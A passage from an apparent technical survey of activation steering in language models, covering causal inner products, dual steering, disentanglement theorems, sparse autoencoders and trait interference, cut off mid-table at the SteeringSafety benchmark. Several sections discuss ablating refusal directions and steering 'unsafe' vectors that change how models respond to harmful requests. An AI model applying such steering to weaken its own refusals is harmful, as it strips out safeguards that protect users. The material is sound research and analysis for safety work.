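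The theorem also does not guarantee that a suitable steering vector exists. In two dimensions, for example, a vector for one of three concepts may have to be orthogonal to two different readout directions, and only the zero vector is orthogonal to both. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to argue that concepts must overlap, since a space with d dimensions has room for at most d mutually orthogonal directions. Two concepts can easily be orthogonal to each other in 4,096 dimensions, but it may not be possible for them to be orthogonal to everything else the model represents.

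Gao and colleagues argue that this overlap makes steering depend on the prompt. Two vectors at the same angle to the ideal direction for a prompt can have different effects, because the remaining part of each vector affects different concepts. They report evidence for this structure across 100 concepts and several models. Researchers can estimate the size of the remaining part in advance but, in Gao and colleagues' account, cannot predict whether it will help or hinder the target concept.

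### Choosing an inner product

Training fixes a model's output probabilities but not the angles between its word vectors. If A is any invertible matrix, replacing every γ(y) by Aγ(y) and every λ by (Aᵀ)⁻¹λ leaves all the products λ·γ(y) unchanged, so the model's predictions stay the same. The angles, however, generally change.

Park and colleagues therefore look for an inner product under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal, which they call a causal inner product. Checking every pair of concepts would be impractical. They instead assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept carries no information about its value on a causally separable one. This assumption leaves a family of possible inner products, from which they choose the simplest:

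⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩ = γ_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_Z

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, with every word in the vocabulary counted equally. The same matrix converts a readout direction into a steering vector:

λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_W

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the coordinates of the word vectors have variances of 1.36 and 0.64 and a covariance of 0.48. The causal inner product of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is then zero, and the formula converts (1, 0) into (1, −0.75), which points in the same direction as (0.8, −0.6).

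Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using pairs of words such as "actor" and "actress". The word pairs for each concept shared a recognisable direction, except those for the relation between a thing and its part. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, while related concepts, such as different verb endings, formed clusters. The ordinary dot product gave similar results in Llama 2 but failed in Gemma-2B, where the causal inner product still worked.

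They also tested steering on 15 contexts where "king" was the most likely next word. The gender vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but barely changed the log-odds of "King" over "king". After "Long live the", a moderate dose made "queen" the most likely word.

This steering experiment adds less evidence than it seems to. By the formulas above, a dose α of the gender vector changes the log-odds of "King" over "king" by exactly

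α⟨γ_W, γ(King) − γ(king)⟩

which is a causal inner product of the kind that the first experiment had already found to be close to zero. Both experiments also concern only the final layer. Lee and colleagues warn against using the theorems to justify claims about intermediate layers, where most steering takes place, and Park and colleagues likewise leave those layers to future work.

### Random concepts also look orthogonal

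*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that near-orthogonality does not show that a model has learned to separate two concepts, because random steering vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal too.

The causal inner product makes this problem worse. It is equivalent to whitening the word vectors (stretching the space until they vary equally in every direction) and then taking the ordinary dot product. The forum version of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* shows that, after whitening, even the random word vectors of an untrained model have the same geometry as those of a trained model. The better results in Gemma-2B could therefore come from whitening alone.

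The clusters of related concepts look more like learned structure, but random vectors could produce some of them too. If the directions for "add" to "adds" and "add" to "adding" are averages over the same verbs, both are computed by subtracting the same base-word vectors. This shared subtraction gives the two directions a cosine similarity of about one half, even when the word vectors are random and of equal length.

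The main target of the objection was a follow-up paper by Park et al., *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which extended the framework from contrasts to categories such as "animal". Lee and colleagues describe a reply based on nested categories. The difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" is almost orthogonal to the vector for "animal", but not if a random vector r replaces the vector for "animal".

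Lee and colleagues find this reply weak, for a reason that is easy to check. Since r is almost orthogonal to the "mammal" vector m,

(m − r)·r ≈ −‖r‖²

which cannot be close to zero. The random comparison thus fails whatever the model has learned. A fairer comparison would use random categories nested in the same way as the real ones.

A small cosine between a truthfulness vector and a refusal vector is weak evidence of anything, because two unrelated random vectors would also have a small cosine. This objection does not affect the theorem or the finding that the gender vector changes gender.

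### Dual steering

Even at the final layer, steering can have large side effects that the log-odds within a pair of words don't show. Suppose the model gives "king" a probability of 0.72 and "King" a probability of 0.18. If steering lowers these to 0.32 and 0.08, the log-odds between them stay the same, but half of the total probability has moved to other words. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of the earlier work in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. Three of them also wrote that earlier work.

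They consider a linear classifier that detects a concept from the context vector λ:

P(concept present | λ) = σ(β·λ + b)

where σ is the function that converts log-odds into probabilities. The usual way to steer with such a classifier is to add β to λ. But β is a rule for measuring context vectors, so it belongs with the word vectors, which play the same role. Park, Nief and colleagues therefore add it to the average word vector that the model predicts:

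φ(λ) = Σ P(y | λ) γ(y)

Each context vector λ has its own φ(λ), apart from degenerate cases. Dual steering looks for the context vector λ′ that satisfies

φ(λ′) = φ(λ) + tβ

They prove that this is the least disruptive way to steer, in the sense that if a context vector minimizes the KL divergence from the original output distribution to the new one, among all context vectors that give β·λ′ a chosen value c, then it has the form above.

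A further assumption, which concerns only the side effects, is that the ratio of male to female probability is the same for every pair of words. Suppose that after "He is my", the model gives "father" a probability of 0.5, "mother" 0.1 and "friend" 0.4. An ideal gender intervention would swap the probabilities of "father" and "mother" and leave "friend" at 0.4. The off-target distribution consists of the total probability of each pair and the probability of each neutral word. Dual steering changes this distribution as little as possible if the assumption holds, so that "uncle" and "aunt" also have a ratio of 5 to 1.

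In practice, the method takes many small steps Δλ, each of which solves

Cov(γ | λ) Δλ = εβ

for a small number ε. This resembles the earlier formula λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, but the covariance now weights each word by its current probability. The steering direction therefore depends on the context and changes along the way. When the model puts nearly all its probability on a few words, the equation may have no solution, so the method adds a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix.

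Park, Nief and colleagues tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B and on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with text. In one test, the context ended with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the goal was to steer the next word toward a third-person verb. At intermediate strengths, ordinary steering moved much of the probability to the unrelated word "to". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Across the concepts they tested, dual steering preserved the off-target distribution better than ordinary steering did on three measures.

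Ordinary steering did better when the added vector was a difference of means. With such a vector, it often kept the total probability of the matched pairs steady, but it could still change the ranking of off-target words.

For two concepts with classifiers β₁ and β₂, dual shifts add and commute in the coordinates φ, since either order gives φ + tβ₁ + sβ₂. But they do not form a group action on all context vectors, because φ is an average of word vectors and cannot leave their convex hull. A large enough shift would move it outside, where no λ corresponds to it. The theorem guarantees the smallest possible side effect, which may not be zero, and it assumes that the classifier stays accurate far from its training data. It is an open question whether a similar method would work at the middle layers.

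### When angles depend on the coordinates

In the definition by Higgins and colleagues, the group consists of changes to the world, such as moving an object. Yao and colleagues use groups to describe changes of coordinates, which alter how someone writes a representation but not what it represents. A claim about a representation should hold in every equivalent coordinate system.

Suppose a change of coordinates turns each activation x into Ax. A steering vector v becomes Av, because it is a difference between activations. A readout direction w must become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w, so that the measured value w·x stays the same. The product of the two is then

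((Aᵀ)⁻¹w)·(Av) = w·v

The theorem by Park, Choe and Veitch has the condition that one concept's steering vector has a zero product with the other's readout direction. If this condition holds in one coordinate system, it holds in all of them. The cosine between two steering vectors, however, can change with the coordinates. It is guaranteed to stay the same only under similarity transformations, which rotate or reflect the space and rescale all directions equally.

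At some points inside a transformer, nothing in the model's computation favors one set of angles between vectors over another. In attention, each token has a query vector q and a key vector k, and the product q·k determines how much one token attends to another. The keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), for example, are orthogonal. Doubling the first coordinate of every key and halving the first coordinate of every query leaves every product q·k unchanged, but the two keys become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.6. A developer could build this rescaling into the weights without changing any of the model's outputs.

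Many models encode word order with rotary position embedding, which rotates pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys. This method allows fewer changes of coordinates, but Yao and colleagues show that each pair can still have its own scale, so the angles between directions remain arbitrary.

KeyDiff, a technique for saving memory, discards stored keys according to the cosines between them, so it could discard different tokens when applied to two sets of weights that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues suggest comparing keys by how much the attention scores would change, on average, if one key replaced the other. This measure gives the same result in all equivalent coordinates.

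Changing the coordinates of queries and keys does not affect the residual stream, so this argument does not rule out meaningful angles in the residual stream. Yao and colleagues also accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model's weights, but they ask researchers who draw wider conclusions to show that the angles are stable across training runs. A developer who steers only one model does not need to show this, but still needs to know the readout directions to predict a cross-effect from the angle between steering vectors.

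### Orthogonal directions in later layers

Orthogonality at one layer does not guarantee that two concepts stay independent, as rescaling by RMSNorm shows. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* with two orthogonal directions that both influence refusal, one computed as a difference of means and the other found by optimisation. On 128 harmful instructions, they measured the cosine similarity between each direction and the activation at the last prompt token in each layer.

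Ablating either direction weakened the expression of the other in later layers. Since the directions were orthogonal, the later layers must have carried the effect from one to the other.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions u and v are representationally independent if, at every layer l examined,

cos(x_l, u) = cos(x_l with v ablated, u)

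cos(x_l, v) = cos(x_l with u ablated, v)

where the ablation applies at every layer. They added a penalty for violating these equations to their search, and in Gemma 2 2B they found a direction that barely affected the difference of means or was affected by it. Such pairs therefore exist, at least approximately.

The exact equations can fail even when neither direction influences the other. For example, the activation (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 with (1, 0). Ablating (0, 1) gives (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1 only because the activation is shorter. The component along (1, 0) is still 3. This effect strengthens the measured expression of the other direction, so it does not explain the weakening that Wollschläger and colleagues observed. Recording the component as well as the cosine would show whether the component changed or only the activation's length did.

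Representational independence also concerns activations, not behaviour. Wollschläger and colleagues found several representationally independent directions that all influenced refusal, so two directions can satisfy the condition and still influence the same behaviour. The condition covers only ablation, so a developer who adds vectors would need a separate test.

### Big Five personality traits

The most direct behavioural test of orthogonality uses the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found cosines of 0.68 between the vectors for openness and extraversion and −0.55 between those for agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested whether removing this overlap would remove the cross-effects.

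They compared the original vectors with five modified sets:

- C1, soft whitening, is meant to shrink the overlaps between all the vectors without forcing them to zero.
- C2, greedy orthogonalisation, takes the vectors in sequence and removes from each one its overlap with the earlier ones.
- C3, selective orthogonalisation, removes only overlaps above a threshold.
- C4, soft projection, removes half of each overlap above the threshold.
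- C5, hard orthonormalisation, makes all the vectors orthogonal at once, in a way that does not depend on their order.

In the Llama model, C1 also made the vectors completely orthogonal, so it was not a softer alternative in practice.

Bhandari and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B up and down on each trait and gave them interview-style personality questions. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. The table shows the absolute difference between steering up and steering down, first for the target trait and then for the most affected other trait:

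| Steered trait | Llama, original | Llama, orthonormal (C5) | Ministral, original | Ministral, orthonormal (C5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 / 3.5 | 2.9 / 3.0 | 3.3 / 3.3 | 3.1 / 2.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 / 2.9 | 2.9 / 2.6 | 2.2 / 2.0 | 2.4 / 2.0 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 / 3.1 | 3.0 / 2.5 | 3.1 / 3.3 | 3.3 / 3.0 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 / 2.8 | 3.7 / 3.1 | 2.7 / 3.3 | 2.8 / 2.3 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 / 3.1 | 3.2 / 3.1 | 0.7 / 1.2 | 0.1 / 1.1 |

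Full orthonormalisation reduced the largest cross-effect by only about 7 percent on average in Llama and 15 percent in Ministral. In Llama, steering openness with the orthonormal vector still raised extraversion by 3.0 points and lowered neuroticism by 3.0, each slightly more than the 2.9-point change in openness.

The cross-effects were also asymmetric. In Llama with orthonormal vectors, steering agreeableness changed extraversion by 2.44 points, while steering extraversion changed agreeableness by 1.25. The cosine between two vectors is the same whichever one is used for steering, so this difference could not have been predicted from the cosine alone.

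The evidence is mixed on whether orthogonalisation weakens steering. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* reports that steering became substantially less effective after strict orthogonalisation. In the later study, orthonormal vectors kept 83 to 94 percent of the original signal in Llama, but their effect on the target traits stayed about the same on average. The clearest loss was for neuroticism in Ministral, where steering was already weak and fell to almost nothing.

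Fluency dropped more clearly after orthogonalisation. For openness in Llama, it fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering down. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that orthogonalisation removes shared components needed for fluent text. However, they took the original fluency scores from their earlier study, so other differences between the studies may have contributed to the drop.

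With the greedy method (C2), steering Llama towards more conscientiousness lowered conscientiousness by 3.0 points, and steering it towards more extraversion lowered extraversion by 3.1. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the damage to the order in which the method processes the vectors. But they also report a retained signal of −1.00 for at least one vector, which means the method reversed it. Standard software for this calculation can reverse signs arbitrarily, so part of the apparent damage may be a sign error that a developer could easily correct.

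The individual scores are uncertain. They mostly move in steps of a tenth, a ninth or an eighth of a point, which suggests that each average covers only eight to ten questions. The study also has no control with random vectors, and a single judge rated every trait. If the judge reads a warm, talkative answer as both extraverted and agreeable, the two scores will rise together whatever happens inside the model.

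The traits may not be separable in the text either. People who score high on one trait often score high on certain others, and the training data probably contains the same pattern. An accurate openness vector might then need a cross-effect, as with Shi's style vector. Orthogonality can still be a useful objective when training vectors to work together, but changing the angle between vectors cannot separate two behaviours that the readouts do not distinguish.

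## What unlabelled data cannot reveal about independent factors

The tests so far start from two directions that a developer has already identified as truthfulness and refusal. Labelling examples takes work, so researchers have long hoped for an algorithm that could find the independent factors in images, texts or activations without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no algorithm can do this for arbitrary data, even with an unlimited amount of it.

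### The impossibility theorem

In their setting, each observation x, such as an image, depends on hidden factors z = (z₁, …, z_d), such as the position and colour of an object. The factors follow a distribution P, and the algorithm receives only x.

Their Theorem 1 assumes that there are at least two factors and that the factors are statistically independent, so that their density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁) ⋯ p(z_d). There are then infinitely many one-to-one maps f, from the set of possible values of z onto itself, with these two properties:

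∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every u

P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for every u

The first line means that changing any one of the old factors changes every new coordinate. The second line means that the new coordinates have exactly the same joint distribution as the old factors, so they are independent too.

The simplest case has two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, that each follow a standard normal distribution. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

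y₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

y₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Both new coordinates have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Since they are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent. The cloud of points (z₁, z₂) is round, so it looks the same after any rotation.

Suppose z₁ sets the brightness of a square in an image and z₂ sets its size. Two other factors, y₁ and y₂, describe the same images equally well, though each changes both brightness and size. The algorithm receives the same images with the same frequencies under either description. If it returns z₁ and z₂, its answer is perfectly disentangled under the first description, but under the second, each output depends on both y₁ and y₂.

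Rotation alone doesn't work for other distributions. If both factors are uniform between 0 and 1, for example, the points fill a square, and the corners of a rotated square stick out of the original one. Locatello and colleagues therefore take a detour through the normal distribution:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which gives independent uniform variables. Call this map g.
2. Convert each percentile into the matching value of a standard normal variable. Call this map h.
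3. Multiply the result by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries. The variables remain independent and standard normal.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distribution.

Altogether,

f(u) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(u))))

Steps 1, 2 and 4 transform each coordinate separately, so only A mixes the factors. Because A has no zero entries, every new coordinate depends on every old one. There are infinitely many such matrices.

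With uniform factors and a 45-degree rotation, the point (0.8, 0.5) maps to (0.72, 0.72) and (0.8, 0.8) maps to (0.50, 0.88). Changing only the second factor therefore changes both new coordinates.

Locatello and colleagues use the common notion of disentanglement, in which each factor has its own coordinate. The group definition by Higgins and colleagues is more lenient, since its subspaces need not line up with the axes. In the normal case, shifting z₂ always moves (y₁, y₂) along the direction (−1, 1), so the rotated representation is still disentangled for shifts of z₁ and z₂. But it is equally disentangled for shifts of y₁ and y₂. A developer who wants to steer brightness alone needs to know which pair of directions is right, and the data do not determine this.

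In the uniform case, the representation also fails the group definition. Raising the second factor from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the new coordinates by (−0.22, 0.16) if the first factor is 0.8 and by (−0.22, 0.22) if it is 0.5. These displacements point in different directions, so the second factor doesn't correspond to a single direction in the new coordinates.

The theorem does not rule out success on particular kinds of data. Locatello and colleagues conclude that an algorithm needs inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) that match the data. Their proof covers only independent factors, but they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

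### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods had the right biases in practice. They compared six kinds of variational autoencoder, a network that encodes each image as a probability distribution over codes and keeps these distributions close to a standard normal. Each kind adds or strengthens a penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. Using six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven image sets, they trained more than 12,000 models and scored them on six measures of disentanglement.

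The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from the random seed, so the same method with the same settings could do well or badly depending on the seed.

Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, showed no clear relationship with disentanglement. They also used labels to choose the best settings in one case and applied those settings elsewhere. With a new seed but the same image set and disentanglement measure, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model 80.7 percent of the time. This fell to 59.3 percent on a different image set, and to 54.9 percent, barely better than chance, when the measure also changed.

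Strengthening the penalties made the coordinates of codes sampled from the encoder less correlated, as intended. But researchers normally use the mean code as the representation, and its coordinates generally became more correlated. More disentangled models did not reliably need fewer examples to learn a later task.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the study, covers more than 14,000 models, eight image sets and seven measures, and reports systematic disagreements between the measures. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by the same researchers, recommends using a few labels or weak supervision, which gives partial information about the factors.

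### What observed changes add

The group definition has a matching impossibility result. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* proves that the same still images can come from several worlds with the same states and group but different group actions. For example, a transformation might change an object's colour from red to green to blue and back to red in one world, but from red to blue to green and back to red in another. Photographs of the object in all three colours are the same in both worlds. A representation that is equivariant for one world is not for the other, because the same transformation leads to a different colour.

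The paper overstates the number of alternative worlds because it counts all six orderings of three colours, which give only two distinct cycles. But a single alternative is enough for the proof.

A transition, which consists of an observation, an action and the next observation, removes this ambiguity. In the colour example, seeing what follows red is enough. The paper describes a network called Forward-VAE that learns from 15,000 transitions of an agent moving on a plane with wrap-around. It assigns a matrix to each action and penalises the error in predicting the next code:

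‖A(action) z_t − z_{t+1}‖²

The network learned almost exactly the rotations that the theory requires, but the researchers had fixed in advance which coordinates each action could change. When they let every matrix mix all the coordinates, the network still learned a linear action but no longer separated horizontal from vertical position. A network can therefore learn the group action from transitions without splitting the space into subspaces. The split needs a further constraint or penalty.

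For a language model, the closest equivalent of a transition is a pair of prompts that differ by a known change, such as a harmless request and a harmful version of it.

### Ways around the theorem

Extra information can distinguish the original coordinates from the rotated ones in the 45-degree example. Suppose the images come in pairs and only one factor changes within each pair, though nobody records which one. Every pair differs in either brightness or size alone in the original coordinates, but in both y₁ and y₂ in the rotated ones. An algorithm that looks for coordinates in which each pair differs in only one will therefore recover the two factors, up to their order and scale. This assumes that the pairs change one factor at a time. If brighter squares were always larger, the pairs would not separate brightness from size.

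Another way to identify the factors is to use auxiliary variables, which are extra observations, such as the time or place of a recording, that affect how the factors are distributed. Suppose that z₁ has variance 1 in the morning and 4 in the afternoon, while z₂ always has variance 1. The covariance of y₁ and y₂ is half the difference between the variances of z₁ and z₂, so it is 0 in the morning and 1.5 in the afternoon. Only the original factors are independent at both times. The method works if the factors are independent given the auxiliary variable and their distributions change in different ways. If both variances quadrupled in the afternoon, the cloud of points would stay round and the ambiguity would remain.

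It is also possible to do without extra data by assuming more about how the factors produce the observations. Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, assume local isometry:

J(z)ᵀJ(z) = I

Here J(z) is the matrix of derivatives of the observation with respect to the factors. The equation means that a small change in the factors produces a change of the same size in the observation, and that different factors change it in perpendicular directions. This rules out the change of coordinates used in the proof, which stretches the space unevenly. In the uniform example, raising the second factor by 0.3 moved the new coordinates by 0.27 in one place and 0.32 in another.

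Local isometry does not rule out a rotation of the factors, so Horan and colleagues also assume that the factors are not normally distributed. They first recover the factors up to a linear map, then look for the directions in which the data are least normal, because a mixture of independent variables tends to be closer to normal than the variables themselves. They prove that, with unlimited data, this recovers every factor up to reordering and rescaling.

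Horan and colleagues tested the method on eight sets of realistic generated images, such as cats that varied in pose and fur colour, and it succeeded on all eight. For one set of cats, the recovered factors had an average correlation of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary autoencoder. However, each set had only two factors, which varied uniformly and independently while everything else stayed fixed, so the data suited the method's assumptions well.

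In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) drop the requirement that the factors be independent. They still require different factors to change the observation in perpendicular directions, but the changes no longer need to have equal size. They also assume that every combination of factor values is possible. Altitude and temperature, for example, are correlated, but a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm. Under these assumptions and a technical condition on how the factors act jointly, they prove that the data determine the factors up to order and rescaling.

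Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Models with a penalty for non-perpendicular effects often came close to recovering the factors, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. Models without the penalty fitted the data equally well but did not recover the factors.

They also modified a variational autoencoder to remove its built-in bias towards perpendicular effects while keeping the pressure towards independence. On a standard set of 3D shapes, one disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18. This suggests that statistical independence was not the main reason such models sometimes worked.

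Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. It does not contradict Theorem 1, which applies only when one makes no assumptions such as perpendicularity or local isometry. In practice, it is hard to know whether these assumptions hold, because both depend on how distances between observations are measured. For activations, the natural choice is the ordinary dot product, but a language model's training does not guarantee that this is the right one.

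*On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) allows dependent factors and any smooth, invertible map from factors to observations, but assumes that the density of the factors jumps at certain values of each factor. Under these assumptions, unlabelled data can determine which interval between jumps each factor lies in, but not its exact value.

### What this means for steering

Theorem 1 allows that a language model could keep truthfulness and refusal in perfectly separate subspaces. It means only that unlabelled activations are not enough to locate them.

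Most steering vectors come from labelled examples, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. In the 45-degree example, suppose a developer knows which images are bright and which are dark. Subtracting the mean of (y₁, y₂) for the dark images from the mean for the bright ones gives a vector along (1, 1), the direction in which only z₁ changes. This works if the squares have the same average size in both sets.

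The theorem does matter for directions that an algorithm finds without labels. The main tool for this in language models is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the version described by Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, it computes

z = σ(W(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b′

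where x is the activation, z is its code and x̂ is the reconstruction. The code has many more entries than the activation, but σ sets nearly all of them to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest. Training adjusts the matrices W and D and the offsets b and b′ to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Each column of D is a direction, usually called a feature. Researchers work out what a feature represents after training, for instance by reading the texts in which its weight is high, and can then add it to activations like any other steering vector.

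Sparsity is an inductive bias. Suppose two concepts rarely occur together, so that most activations lie along (1, 0) or (0, 1). A dictionary with these two directions needs one feature for each of these activations, whereas a dictionary rotated by 45 degrees needs two. A sparse autoencoder limited to one active feature at a time will therefore have lower reconstruction error with the original directions.

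This preference does not always lead to a unique answer. For example, if a dictionary has the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and each activation can use two features, the activation (2, 1) is both 2(1, 0) + 1(0, 1) and 1(1, 0) + 1(1, 1). *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of these features, gives the classical condition for uniqueness. It uses the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2k, an activation can be written in only one way with at most k features. The spark in the example is 3, which is enough for one feature per activation but not for two.

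Nelson and colleagues prove that even a completely stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. For some dictionaries, a second encoder can reconstruct the activations to within the same error while using different features for some of them. Two training runs could therefore produce the same directions but differ in which ones they mark as present in a given prompt. They also show that the codes are nearly unique under certain conditions, including that reconstruction is accurate, that features are distinct enough when they appear together, and that no two features always occur together. If truthfulness and refusal always rose and fell together in the training text, a single feature could represent both and would save space in the code.

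Other results depend on sparsity too. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features are identifiable if, among other conditions, each data point has a limited number of features and the features are nearly orthogonal. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that features can be fully recovered in the extreme case where almost every activation contains at most one feature. A prompt in which truthfulness and refusal both matter does not fit that case.

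Nelson and colleagues call a sparse autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs give nearly the same result. They point out that recovering the true concepts requires identifiability. Identifiability does not guarantee that a feature matches a human concept, or that two features can be steered independently.

### Several vectors with the same effect

Labels specify which behaviour a steering vector should change, but they may not determine a unique vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that infinitely many vectors have the same effect. For a small strength α, adding αv to an activation changes the model's output scores by about αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order.

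The argument is correct if such a v₀ exists for all relevant prompts, but the evidence for that is weak. Venkatesh and Kurapath collected activations from 200 prompts and found that they varied in only about 60 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can span at most 200 dimensions. The output could also depend on directions along which the activations vary little, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check this.

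In their main experiment, they steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on five traits, including truthfulness and politeness, with and without a random orthogonal vector added to the steering vector. Classifiers scored the replies almost the same either way. The average standardised difference was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, about what sampling noise would produce with 100 independent replies per condition. But the added vectors had length one, so they would change little if the steering vector were much longer.

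A second test added orthogonal vectors of matched length and measured the output scores directly. These vectors changed the scores 54 to 105 percent as much as the steering vector did. The two interventions were therefore clearly different, though a classifier for a single trait may not detect the difference.

This difference could be useful for independent control. In the earlier example with readout directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the vectors (1, 0) and (1, −0.75) have the same effect on the first readout, but only (1, −0.75) leaves the second readout unchanged. A developer who measures both behaviours can choose the vector that changes one with less effect on the other.

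### Concepts that vary together in the prompts

Labelled contrasts can also mislead, because averaging does not remove other systematic differences between the two sets of prompts. Suppose harmfulness lies along (1, 0) and a legal warning along (0, 1), and that warnings appear in 90 percent of the harmful examples and 10 percent of the harmless ones. The difference of means is then (1, 0.8). More examples would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the warning component.

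In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such mixtures. In one experiment they compared safe and unsafe replies from a safety dataset, and in another, medical questions and answers with general instructions. They matched each activation from the first kind of text with the most similar one from the second, then trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. It had 16 features, of which about four were active at a time. Language models then described what each feature did when used for steering and filtered out irrelevant, unclear or redundant features.

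The vector for "unsafe" contained several topics, including cyberattacks, propaganda and manipulative relationships. It also contained a component that made the model describe requests as illegal or withhold the details. This component worked against the rest of the vector, which helps explain why steering with the whole vector did not reliably make the models less safe. Removing it changed the models' responses to harmful requests, mainly at the earlier of the two layers tested. A vector that a developer labels "unsafe" can therefore include part of the refusal behaviour that a second vector is meant to control.

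Hiramatsu and colleagues measured each vector's consistency by steering replies to 128 instructions, having a language model name the main concept that steering had introduced into each reply, and computing the average similarity of the names. The separated features were more consistent than the difference of means in seven of the eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. In Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15, for example, the score on the safety data rose from 0.19 to 0.55. In the eighth combination, the difference of means already represented almost nothing but cyberattacks. A comparison with filtered random candidates showed that filtering accounts for part of the improvement.

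Hiramatsu and colleagues claim behavioural, not geometric, independence. Their evidence is that different features shift the replies in distinguishable directions. This does not rule out cross-effects, since two vectors can have clearly different effects and still both change the refusal rate. The method also relies on an unsupervised step, so another training run might divide the same steering vector differently.

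*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) proposes a signal-to-noise ratio for predicting whether a steering vector is clean. The ratio is the squared length of the difference of means divided by the total variance within the two sets. Across six models and 38 datasets, it correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the vector steered the model. In artificial data with a known true direction, it had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the vector matched that direction.

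The artificial data, however, contained only random interference, which tended to average out because it was unrelated to the labels. A concept that always accompanies the target would lengthen the difference of means and could raise the ratio, so a vector with a high ratio may still represent more than one concept.

Balancing the prompts is a more direct remedy. If legal warnings are equally common in the harmful and harmless examples, the difference of means in the example above becomes (1, 0). For truthfulness, a developer can pair both harmful and harmless questions with true and false answers, so that harmfulness cancels out of the difference.

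A refusal vector computed from replies is harder to balance for truthfulness, because a bare refusal is neither true nor false. Suppose the activation's truthfulness coordinate is 1 for true answers, −1 for false answers and 0 for refusals. Subtracting the mean activation for true answers from the mean for refusals gives a refusal vector with a truthfulness component of −1. Subtracting the mean for an equal mixture of true and false answers gives a component of 0. Whether the refusal vector also moves the truthfulness coordinate therefore depends on which answers the developer compares the refusals with.

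## How steering one safety behaviour changes the others

Even a steering vector made from balanced prompts can affect behaviours that the developer didn't think to balance. Finding these side effects requires measuring many behaviours. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) steered five behaviours in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and measured the effects on 18 data sets. It steered one behaviour at a time, so its results cover cross-effects but not interactions between vectors.

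### The SteeringSafety benchmark

The benchmark groups its data sets into nine "perspectives":

| Perspective | What the data sets test | Data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Whether the model complies with harmful requests | SALAD-Bench |
| Explicit bias | Agreement with toxic statements about groups | ToxiGen |
| Implicit bias | Stereotypes in multiple-choice questions | BBQ |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Faithfulness to a supplied text | Three parts of FaithEval |
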